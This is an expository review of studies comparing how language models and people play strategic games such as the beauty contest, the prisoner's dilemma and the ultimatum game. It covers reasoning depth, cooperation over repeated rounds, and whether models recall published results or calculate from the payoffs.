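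The third game, which Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford introduced in 2006, is a two-person guessing game with different rules for each player. One player might choose between 100 and 900 and aim for half of the other's number, while the other chooses between 100 and 500 and aims for 1.5 times the first player's number. A level-1 first player expects the other to choose at random, which averages 300, and names 150. A level-1 second player expects an average of 500 and aims for 750, but can go no higher than 500. A level-2 first player expects that choice of 500 and names 250, so an extra step of reasoning can raise a choice as well as lower it.

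| | Beauty contest (two thirds) | Two-person guessing game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.86 | – | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | – | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking | 4.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| o1-preview | 4.42 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| People | 0.00 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

The blanks are for two models that could not work out the best reply in the guessing game even when they knew the opponent's number. The reasoning models did better than the standard ones in this game, and o1-preview reasoned about one step further than people. In the 11–20 game, however, people reasoned about two steps further than the best model.

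Before the 11–20 game, every model correctly stated the best reply to a known request, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain their shallow play. The models had trouble predicting what the other player would ask for.

These estimates should be interpreted cautiously, especially the human estimate of 0.00 in the beauty contest. It comes from Nagel's data, in which almost half of the choices were close to level 1 or level 2, and its confidence interval extends to 1.09. The estimate was 3.01 for a different group of people, who played a version that did not state the number of players. The method also fits badly when answers form separate clusters. Its estimate for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in the 11–20 game is only 1.00, although under the simpler level-k model Gemini's reasoning was at least comparable to people's.

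Small changes to the beauty contest also lowered the estimates. When Kader and Lee raised the target to four thirds of the average, which moves the equilibrium from 0 to 100, o1-preview's estimate fell from 4.42 steps to 0.95 and every other model's fell to 0. The human estimate was 0.36. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly learned from versions in which the numbers go down with each step of reasoning.

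Jia, Yuan and colleagues, in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models on a wider range of situations, using 13 games that are each defined by a small table of payoffs. Each model played each game 30 times. They then estimated the number of reasoning steps, assuming that players choose options with higher payoffs more often but not always, and that deeper reasoners make fewer mistakes.

The ranking again depended on the game. OpenAI's o1 reached 4.74 steps in a competitive game but only 0.14 in a game that mixed competition with cooperation, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.08 in the first and 2.72 in the second. Jia and colleagues also found that longer written reasoning did not consistently lead to better decisions.

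A low score in these games need not mean shallow reasoning. In one example, two players each choose A or B. If both choose A, they earn 8 each, and if both choose B, they earn 5 each. If they choose differently, the player who chose B earns 7 and the other earns nothing. Against a random partner, A earns 4 on average and B earns 6, so a level-1 player chooses B, and so does everyone at a higher level. Two players who trust each other to choose A would earn the most and have no reason to switch, but this method would score them as shallow reasoners.

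### How people play against models

People's choices in these games also depend on whether they think they are facing a person or a model. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played a three-player beauty contest for a £3 prize, once against two other students and once against ChatGPT and Claude. The students chose an average of 29 against people and 23 against the models. Half of them chose lower numbers against the models, by 18 points on average.

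Much of the difference came from students who switched to 0. Most of them were among the 12 strongest strategic reasoners, whom Barak and Costa-Gomes identified partly by whether they had found the dominant strategy in a two-player contest. Students who chose 0 said they expected the models to reason well. Surprisingly, some also expected the models to cooperate. If all three players choose 0, they share the prize.

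The students had overestimated their opponents, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, which both named 50, the level-0 choice. The mistake did not hurt the students' chances of winning, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both name 50.

Practice may account for part of the drop from 29 to 23. Every student faced the models last, after six contests against people and a task predicting other students' choices. They received no feedback in between, but Roberto Weber found in 2003 that players choose lower numbers as they repeat this game, even without feedback.

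The students' explanations nonetheless show that many had the models' abilities in mind. People may therefore choose lower numbers against models than they would against each other, so researchers should not use records of such games as the human benchmark for ordinary play. The MobLab records that Huang and colleagues used avoid this problem because the people in them played against other people.

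## Cooperation, coordination and change over repeated rounds

A player in a one-round game has to guess what strangers will do from little more than the rules. When the same players meet again, they can use each other's earlier choices to predict what will happen next, and they can reward or punish those choices. A model can therefore differ from people in how it starts, how it reacts to others' choices, or both.

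### Taking turns

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two older OpenAI models play 1,224 games against each other and against copies of themselves. In each game, two players chose between two options in each of ten rounds. A model's score was its earnings as a share of the most it could have earned if both players had always chosen the options best for that model.

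GPT-4 scored highest overall, with 0.99 in games where one outcome is best for both players, 0.87 in games like the prisoner's dilemma, and 0.80 in games where both players want to match but prefer different options. These scores are only roughly comparable, because two players often cannot both get their best outcome. GPT-4's weaknesses are clearer in the tests against simple programs.

In the prisoner's dilemma that Akata and colleagues used, two cooperators earn 8 points each, two defectors earn 5 each, and a lone defector earns 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. GPT-4 began by cooperating. Against a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. Because the program never retaliated, GPT-4 earned 90 points, compared with the 72 it would have earned by going back to cooperating, but the pair together earned only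 100 points instead of 154.

People forgive more readily when they know that others sometimes make mistakes. GPT-4 also started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. An earlier version of the paper, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), reports that this happened in round 3.

The same inflexibility lost GPT-4 points in the Battle of the Sexes. In this game, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they go to different events, neither gets anything. People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns. The table shows what happened when GPT-4, whose payoffs favoured football (F), played a program that alternated between football and ballet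 (B).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program's choice | F | B | F | B | F | B | F | B | F | B | |
| GPT-4's choice | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | F | |
| GPT-4's points | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Points from taking turns | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 85 |

In the first round the program chose football, GPT-4's preferred option. The mismatch in round 2 might have been an accident, but by the end of round 4 the program had alternated twice. GPT-4 still chose football in every later round and earned 35 points less than it could have. It did the same when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the options or the story around the game.

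GPT-4 recognised the program's pattern but did not use it when choosing its own moves. When Akata and colleagues asked it to predict the program's next choice, it was right from round 5 onwards, and from round 3 when it watched the same game as an outsider. The GPT-4o agents in the trust game similarly ignored their partners' record of punishing. When GPT-4 had to predict the program's choice before making its own, it began to take turns about halfway through the game. If it chose football in the first five rounds and matched the program from round 6, it would have earned 71 points.

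The researchers then had 195 people play both games against GPT-4, with or without this extra step. In the Battle of the Sexes, people matched GPT-4 more often and earned more when it predicted first. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's earnings did not clearly change. Nobody played against another person, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-4 with the extra step coordinates as well as people do. Without the extra step, GPT-4 adapted less than people who learn to take turns.

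Some later models coordinate better. In the repeated Battle of the Sexes games of *FAIRGAME* (2025), agents running Claude 3.5 matched almost perfectly by the end and those running GPT-4o did so moderately often, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Two agents can match by always choosing the same event, so a high rate of matching doesn't prove that they take turns.

### One-round games with many different payoffs

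The strongest evidence that models can reproduce human cooperation comes from single-round games. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) copied an experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played single rounds against random opponents. Two cooperators always earned 10 points each, and two defectors 5 each. A lone cooperator earned *S*, which varied from 0 to 10, and a lone defector earned *T*, which varied from 5 to 15, giving 121 different games.

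Only the games with *T* above 10 and *S* below 5 are prisoner's dilemmas. When *T* is below 10 and *S* is above 5, cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. In most of the remaining games, the best choice depends on what the other player chooses.

Three small open models played each of the 121 games 20 times. The table shows their average cooperation rates and how closely their rates across the games followed those of people and the Nash equilibrium.

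| | Average cooperation (%) | Correlation with people | Correlation with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 | – | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 72 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50 | 0.78 | – |

Llama predicted people's cooperation better than equilibrium theory did, and Qwen played close to the equilibrium. A game with *S* = 6 and *T* = 9 shows how people differ from the theory. Cooperating earns 10 instead of 9 if the other player cooperates, and 6 instead of 5 if the other defects, so a player who cares only about money cooperates. However, a lone cooperator earns three points less than the defector. People cooperated much more when *S* was at least as large as *T*, so that a cooperator could not fall behind, and Llama's choices changed at the same point.

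Llama's cooperation rates match people's closely in their overall pattern across games, but less closely in individual games. The mean squared difference between the two was 0.031, or a typical gap of about 18 percentage points per game. Part of this gap is due to chance, because 20 plays give only a rough estimate of a cooperation rate.

This match also took a lot of preparation. When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked for a one-letter answer, Llama's choices looked almost random. They then asked for longer answers, guided the model through a comparison of the payoffs, and had Qwen reject answers with logical errors. They chose the versions of the guidance and the filter that produced the most cooperation in games where *S* was at least as large as *T*, because they considered cooperation the only sensible choice there. People also cooperate most in those games, so this tuning may have helped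 produce the match. It cannot be the whole explanation, because under the same procedure Qwen still followed the equilibrium and Mistral resembled neither people nor the equilibrium.

### Ten rounds of the same game

Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark tests behaviour over time. It includes a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the bargaining and trust games, the 11–20 game, and a game in which a group has to settle on a common name. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, played the games on a single consumer graphics card. Bin Tareaf published the human reference values and equivalence margins about three hours before the first recorded run in August 2026, so the results could not influence the margins.

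In the public goods game, four copies of a model each received 20 points per round for ten rounds. People contribute about 50% of their endowment in the first round and 15% in the last, and a model counted as a match if it came within ten percentage points of these values. In the prisoner's dilemma, human cooperation ranged from 20% to 50%. The table shows each model's averages, with matches in bold.

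| | Cooperation in the dilemma (%) | Contribution, round 1 (%) | Contribution, round 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20–50 | 50 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95 | 15 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85 | **50** | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | **57** | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | **40** | 48 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 | **50** | 89 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | **50** | 99 |
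| Phi-3 mini | 83 | **53** | 79 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | **54** | 78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | **55** | 97 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 73 | – | – |

In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with enough data matched people's first contribution, but none matched their last. Contributions rose over the rounds in seven models, stayed level in three, and fell only in Qwen3-32B, which started far below people and ended at zero. In the dilemma, no model's cooperation rate was within the human range.

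The first-round matches are weaker evidence than they appear, because half of the endowment is an obvious choice for any player with no reason to pick another amount. Qwen3-14B contributed exactly half in the first round of every run.

A very simple program matched human behaviour more closely than the models did. Bin Tareaf ran a rule for conditional cooperation in the same game, and its contributions fell from 48% to 7%, close to the human values at the start and end. To see why contributions fall under such a rule, suppose three players each contribute the average of what the other three contributed in the previous round, while a fourth always contributes nothing. If the three start with 10 points, each contributes (10 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 6.7 in round 2. Their contributions then keep falling by a third each round, to 4.4 in round 3 and 0.3 in round 10. Contributions in real groups fall more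 slowly, but the mechanism is similar.

If a fourth player like the other three replaced the free rider, all four would contribute 10 points in every round. Groups made of four copies of one model might lack a free rider, so level contributions do not prove that a model ignores the others. But seven of the models raised their contributions, which players who only match each other would not do.

Another simple program, which learns to repeat choices that were rewarded, cooperated in 42% of prisoner's dilemma rounds, within the human range. But its contributions in the public goods game barely fell over the rounds, whereas human contributions decline.

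The models also reacted to punishment differently from people. In one version of the public goods game, players could spend one point after each round to take three points from another player. This option raises contributions in human groups, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models for which a comparison was possible, in one case by 53% of the endowment. Contributions tended to fall more in models that spent more on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished anybody, and their contributions did not change.

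### Why Llama can match people in one study and not in the other

The two studies share several models. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 40% of the time across the one-round games and 94% of the time in SILICA's repeated dilemma. Qwen2.5-7B followed the equilibrium in the first study, which means defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, but it cooperated in every round of the second. Since the models are largely the same, the difference must come from the tasks and methods.

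The most important difference is that Cera Palatsi and colleagues tested whether models respond to payoffs as people do, while SILICA's comparison with people used a single set of payoffs for each repeated game and tested how play develops. A model can respond to payoffs much as people do and still be poor at matching how their play changes over rounds. Repetition also gives players a reason to cooperate from the start. Cera Palatsi and colleagues had rewritten their instructions to stress that each game had only one round, because models kept trying to influence later rounds.

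The studies also differ in how much the models reasoned before each choice. The one-round study used only long answers, most of which had passed a logic check, whereas SILICA's models returned only an action and, optionally, a reason. In one of Bin Tareaf's rewording tests, telling Qwen3-8B to think step by step cut its cooperation by 99 percentage points.

The two results also depend on different standards. A correlation of 0.89 shows that Llama cooperates more in the games where people cooperate more, even if its rates are too high or too low. With a typical gap of 18 points, Llama would miss a ten-point margin in many individual games. Both results can therefore be true. A researcher might reasonably use Llama to guess which of two one-round games will produce more cooperation, but not to forecast how a group will behave by round ten.

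### Conditional cooperation without a decline

One explanation for the missing decline is that models do not revise their behaviour as a game goes on. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using 360 combinations of model size, training, numerical precision, prompt wording and temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

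People in the Swiss experiment used as the benchmark contributed 0.91 fewer tokens each round, out of an endowment of 20. The models' average contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size. Contributions fell in only a few combinations, all of which used the 3-billion-parameter model with a competitive prompt, and the steepest fall was 0.63 tokens per round.

Teo also told the models what the others had contributed on average and asked how much they would contribute. In this test, the largest model behaved much more like people. Its contribution rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. The increase was 0.25 to 0.34 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.12 to 0.23 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

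Teo concludes that models pick a level of reasoning that suits the type of game and then keep to it, without updating their beliefs between rounds. This is plausible, but the slope alone does not establish it, because contributions also depend on what a player gives when others give nothing. If a group starts at 10 tokens and everyone then contributes 1 token plus 0.6 times the others' average in the previous round, contributions fall to 7, then 5.2, and eventually approach 2.5. If everyone instead contributes 8 tokens plus 0.6 times that average, contributions rise to 14, then 16.4, and approach 20. Both groups respond equally strongly to what others do. Contributions could therefore rise even in a model that responds to each round, if it gives enough when others give nothing.

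Behaviour in the final round supports Teo's reading more directly. The 32-billion-parameter model distinguished between games with and without a fixed end, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when there was no fixed end. At all but one temperature, however, it contributed its usual amount in the last round, even when the prompt identified that round as the last. People typically contribute less then. These models therefore adapted less than people did, both from round to round and at the end. Affonso's benchmark, which included larger commercial models, did find defection in the last round, so the result may not hold beyond the sizes Teo tested.

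### When players expect to meet again

The prospect of future rounds gives people a reason to cooperate, since a partner can reward them later. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) repeated a well-known test of this effect with six models. In some games, the models knew the number of rounds in advance. In others, a random draw after each round decided whether they would play another, and they knew the odds.

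The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices. It gives separate simple averages for the two Claude models and the other four models (GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1) because the two groups behaved so differently.

| Length of the game | People | Two Claude models | Other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 10 | 31 | 9 |
| 2 rounds | 10 | 31 | 16 |
| 4 rounds | 21 | 36 | 18 |
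| No chance of another round | 9 | 81 | 9 |
| 50% chance | 27 | 83 | 20 |
| 75% chance | 38 | 82 | 14 |

A game with no chance of another round is the same as a one-round game, and people treated the two alike. Both Claude models cooperated far more when the instructions mentioned another round, even though the stated chance of one was zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rose from 38% to 100%. Raising the chance to 75% made almost no further difference to either model.

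The other four models cooperated about as rarely as people when no further round was possible, but they did not become steadily more cooperative as the chance of another round rose. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever cooperated in any version. Overall, the models responded less than people did to the odds of another round. Akata and colleagues similarly report that GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when the chance of continuing varied.

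Keeping the same partner matters to people as well. In a 2022 experiment with 100 rounds, people cooperated 56% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28% when their partners changed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared these results with those of five small open models.

Qwen2.5-7B cooperated in every round of both versions, as it did in SILICA. Falcon 7B stayed close to full cooperation, and Gemma 7B's rate fell only from 93% to 88% when partners changed. These three models adapted much less than people did. Phi mini and Llama 3.1 8B adapted in the opposite direction from people, cooperating more with changing partners, and Phi mini's rate rose from 28% to 50%.

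This is weaker evidence than SILICA's, because the results seem to come from one 100-round game per model and version. In the version with changing partners, one of the two agents also had no memory of earlier rounds, so the versions differed in more than whether the partner changed. The human results are still a useful check on SILICA, because the 56% cooperation rate with a fixed partner is above the range that Bin Tareaf counts as human, which means that range does not fit every version of the game. Raising its upper limit to 56% would still not include any of SILICA's models, because ten of them cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%.

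Unconditional cooperation can look like good play when both players are copies of the same model, but it would earn nothing against someone who always defects. Qwen earned 300 points in each version, while people averaged 212 with a fixed partner and 157 with changing ones.

### Learning an opponent's habits

Players cannot gain by cooperating in rock-paper-scissors, because one player's win is the other's loss. In the equilibrium of the ordinary game, both players choose at random. A player can do better than that only if the opponent's choices follow a pattern and the player notices it.

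Zheng and colleagues had the same six models play against two programs, each of which followed a simple rule 80% of the time. The sticky program's rule was to repeat its move after a win and, after a loss, to switch to the move that would have beaten its last one. The shifting program's rule was to repeat its move after a loss and, after a win, to switch to the move that its last one would have beaten.

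| Average wins minus losses | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Against the sticky program | +2.0 | +4.5 |
| Against the shifting program | +6.4 | −6.4 |

Much of this happened because the models, after a loss, often switched to the move that their last one would have beaten. Suppose a model plays rock, loses to paper and switches to scissors. Scissors beats the sticky program, which plays paper again, but loses to the shifting program, which moves from paper to rock. Against the shifting program, the model then switches to paper while the program moves to scissors, so the model loses again.

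When people faced the shifting program, they repeated winning moves over 20 percentage points more often, which works because that program usually repeats a losing move. The models barely adjusted. DeepSeek-R1 did worst, with about 20 more losses than wins in 50 rounds, so training in extended reasoning did not solve the problem. Each model played each program only three times, so the individual scores are uncertain, but as a group these models adapted less than people.

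Newer models have reversed this result in a similar game. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four reasoning models with 411 people who had each played 300 rounds against one of 15 programs. Some programs followed a fixed pattern, such as playing whatever would beat the opponent's previous move, and others looked for patterns in the opponent's play.

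Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 beat the programs with fixed patterns more often than people did. These models found the patterns sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. People did no better than chance against the three most complex of these programs, while the three models did better than people against two of them. Neither people nor models beat the most complex one. The smaller GPT OSS 120B won less often as the game went on.

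To find out what the models did differently from people, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves short programs, to create programs that predict each player's next move. They then compared the simplest programs that predicted people and models well. The program for people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The programs for the two Gemini models counted how often each move followed each of the opponent's previous moves, and the one for GPT-5.1 used an even larger table.

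For example, an opponent who cycles through rock, paper and scissors plays each move a third of the time. Counting how often each move occurs doesn't help predict the next one, but counting which move follows which predicts it every time. People can still learn to beat this opponent, and the program that best described them accounts for this by also recording which replies had succeeded in similar situations. These programs describe behaviour and need not match what happens inside a person or a model. The program that best described people predicted the models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, which suggests that the models were not just faster versions of human players.

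The studies used different opponents and numbers of rounds, so better models may not be the only reason for the change from losing to winning. But Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier ten-round experiment in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 did worse than people. On that evidence, leading models went from adapting less than people to adapting faster within about two years. A simulation of human players with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now be inaccurate for a different reason, because the simulated players would spot an opponent's pattern sooner than people do.

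## Recalling published experiments instead of working from the payoffs

Language models are trained on text that includes the rules of famous games, their theoretical solutions and the results of experiments with people. A model may therefore repeat a known answer instead of working one out from the payoffs. Researchers call this problem contamination because material from the test has leaked into the training text.

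Testing a model on a game in its familiar form cannot show whether it recalls the answer or calculates it, since both may lead to the same choice. If a researcher rewords the game but keeps the payoffs, a model that calculates should play as before, while one that relies on recognising the game may not. If the researcher changes the payoffs but keeps the familiar wording, a model that calculates should adjust its choice, while one that relies on recall should keep giving the old answer.

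It is less clear which answer a model would recall for the ultimatum game. Textbooks explain that a responder should accept any positive amount, but also report that people often reject offers below about 30%.

Gao and colleagues chose the 11–20 game because it is less famous than the beauty contest. To check how well models knew each game, they asked them for its instructions 100 times. The models gave the beauty contest's instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time, but even the best model did so for the 11–20 game only 2.9% of the time. This is consistent with their shallow play in the 11–20 game, but the games also differ in other ways, and a model that can recite the rules may not know a good answer. In Bin Tareaf's experiments, whether a model could name a game from its instructions did not predict how it played.

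Few studies can rule out the possibility that models are recalling published experiments. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review by Anthis and colleagues in which only one of 53 studies compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

### The prisoner's dilemma in other words

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) changed the prisoner's dilemma prompt step by step. Each of four models played 50 rounds against a copy of itself, without first writing out its reasoning. The original prompt included the game's name and a statement that mutual defection was the equilibrium. The researchers removed the statement, then the name. Next they doubled every payoff and added one, which leaves the best choice unchanged. Finally, they relabelled Cooperate and Defect as Circle and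 Square.

The table shows how often the first player cooperated.

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B (%) | Llama 3 70B (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) | Qwen2.5-72B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Equilibrium not stated | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Game not named | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models cooperated almost all the time when the option was called Cooperate, and about half the time or less when it was not. They were not repeating the textbook solution, because they cooperated even when the prompt stated it. Llama 3 8B's defection depended on recognising the game. It seemed to have worked out the equilibrium when the name was present, but it stopped defecting consistently without it.

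Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also tracked which action Llama 3 8B's internal activity favoured at each layer. With the usual labels, the probability of cooperating rose to about 95% in the late layers, then fell to about 39% in the final layer. With the labels Circle and Square, the late rise disappeared.

The models still did poorly at working from the payoffs when the labels were neutral. In 48 games with random payoffs, Qwen2.5-72B's play came close to an equilibrium 42% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B's 17%, Llama 3 8B's 8% and Llama 3 70B's never. In the six of these games that were social dilemmas, the three larger models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026) cites a similar result by Tewolde and colleagues, who found that models consistently defect in one-round dilemmas when the prompt contains no loaded wording.

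*Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared how language models handle famous games and anonymous games with random payoffs. Qwen3.5-9B was always right on the famous games. In the anonymous games, one player's gain was the other's loss. The best of the model's four attempts at each came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two options per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

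The anonymous games may also be harder, because some require a precise random mixture of options. But difficulty cannot explain the whole drop, because in the two-option games, choosing each player's option with the least bad worst outcome comes close enough to a solution 72% of the time. Showing the model three solved examples lowered its success from 34% to 10%, and Nie and colleagues attribute this to the model copying a template. Further training on solved games with two or three options raised its success on five-option games from 2% to 61%, so the model could learn to approximate solutions to games it had never seen.

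### When rejecting an offer pays 40 points

Both of these studies removed the cues that help a model recognise a game. Bin Tareaf's SILICA benchmark instead keeps a game recognisable but changes its payoffs, so that the remembered answer is no longer the best one.

In the altered ultimatum game, the players divide 100 points, but a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants as many points as possible should refuse offers below 40 and accept offers above it. A responder who relies on memory of how people play the standard game would still refuse only offers below about 30.

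| Offer | Remembering the human threshold | Calculating from the new payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | reject | reject |
| 37 | accept | reject |
| 45 | accept | accept |

Only offers between 30 and 40 points separate the two. The first version of the test rarely produced such offers because the same model played both roles, and seven of the nine models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave every responder the same offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points) and ran twenty games for each offer in both the ordinary and the altered version.

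The next table shows what happened to each model's threshold, the highest offer it tended to reject, when rejecting began to pay.

| Change in threshold | Models |
|---|---|
| Moved to where the payoffs put it | DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) |
| Moved up | Qwen3-14B (25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (33 to 40) |
| Appeared at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
| Moved down | Qwen2.5-14B (33 to 10), Mistral 7B (50 to 45) |
| Did not move | Gemma 2 9B, Qwen1.5-7B, Qwen3-4B |
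| No threshold in the altered game | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B |

DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the twelve, rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Bin Tareaf counts it as the only model with the correct threshold. Excluding Qwen2.5-7B may be slightly too strict, since a responder loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 40.

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of recall. It had no acceptance threshold in the ordinary game, but in the altered game it had one at the usual human value. It accepted offers of 33 and 37, which earned it 7 and 3 points less than rejecting them would have.

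Most of the other models do not fit this pattern. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, even taking 10 points when rejecting would have earned it 40. It may have been recalling the textbook advice to accept any positive amount, or ignoring the new rule. Gemma 2 and Qwen1.5 rejected nearly every offer in the ordinary game, where rejecting never earns more than accepting. A model that rejects nearly everything can seem to follow the altered payoffs if a researcher checks only how often it rejects.

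Eleven of the twelve models have at most 14 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about leading models. The one reasoning model succeeded, which suggests that reasoning training helps, but that model is small and distilled (trained on a larger model's output), and it completed only part of the benchmark.

SILICA also includes an altered prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating always earns more. Qwen3-32B cooperated throughout the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. People defect more in the last round of the ordinary game. A player has no reason to defect in any round of the altered game, so these defections look like a remembered pattern of play. Three of the ten models with enough data showed the same pattern.

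### Changes of form

Swapping the order in which two actions were listed lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B, which neither recall nor calculation can explain. Such large effects were rare. Bin Tareaf found that behaviour changed significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons when only the presentation of the information changed, for example when the prompt told the history of play as a story instead of a table, and in 56 of 111 when the content changed, for example through a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step.

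The effect of a small wording change can also depend on the rest of the prompt. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested prompts with a choice already filled in. In two social dilemmas, trivially rewording the line that presented this default could make a model that rarely followed it follow it often.

The order of a list also made one result look like recall. In SILICA's naming game, 24 players meet in random pairs, and each pair tries to pick the same name from a list of ten. All the players saw the names in the same order, and with five of the models, each of the first twenty pairs chose the first name, as if the players already knew how the experiment ends. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each player, groups of these models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree on a name, instead of 50, the earliest point at which the benchmark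 could register agreement. The groups still settled on the same name as one another, so the models also shared a preference for that name.

### Teo's proposal

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, published in May 2026, Teo turns recall into a general explanation of why models and people play differently. The first premise is a common way of describing human behaviour in economics:

human choice = classical solution + δ.

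The classical solution is what a fully rational player would choose, and δ is the amount added to it to get what people actually choose. In Nagel's beauty contest, the classical solution is 0 and the average δ is 36.7.

The second premise is that δ arises because people cannot carry out the full calculation and use shortcuts instead. The third is that models have read worked solutions to famous games and retrieve them, which bypasses the limits that produce δ in people. Teo concludes that a model chooses the classical solution in a famous game. In an unfamiliar game, the model has to calculate, and Teo expects its errors to reflect patterns in its training text rather than human limits.

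Some results fit this explanation. Llama 4 Maverick averaged 2.8 in a rerun of Nagel's contest. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing either to take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or to pass. A player who reasons backward from the last turn would take at once. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B took the larger share almost every time at most decision points.

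Many others do not fit, as the table shows. The one-round dilemma figures come from Brookins and DeBacker's study of GPT-3.5, which Teo cites.

| Game | Classical solution | People | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, share given | 0% | 28% | 46% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| One-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | 0% | 37% | 65% (GPT-3.5) |
| Beauty contest, number chosen | 0 | 36.7 | 44.4 (Qwen2.5-32B) |

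In each case, the model is further from the classical solution than people are. Teo's own survey of 15 studies includes several in which models were fairer or more cooperative than people. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B cooperated in almost every round of a prisoner's dilemma when they answered without reasoning. A model that recalled only the classical solution would have defected.

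The second premise is also doubtful for some games. In the dictator game, a player with $10 needs little computation to see that keeping it all pays best. People who give some away probably care about fairness, so more computing power would not remove this part of δ.

Teo acknowledges that the first premise is partly true by definition, because δ is defined as whatever separates people's choices from the solution. Teo also allows a different benchmark, such as level-k reasoning, when the Nash equilibrium is implausible. If the benchmark in Nagel's contest is the level-2 choice of 22.2, the average δ shrinks from 36.7 to 14.5, and GPT-4o's average of 22.0 changes from strong evidence against the theory to near-perfect confirmation of it. So researchers would have to choose the benchmark before seeing the results.

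To give δ more content, Teo proposes four tests of whether it has a human structure:

- It should vary with features of the game, such as the stakes or whether the opponent is identifiable.
- It should be skewed in the direction that a known bias, such as loss aversion, predicts.
- In repeated games, a person's choice should depend on their previous one, while a model's should not.
- It should stay stable in people across at least five wordings of the same game, while a model's answers should shift.

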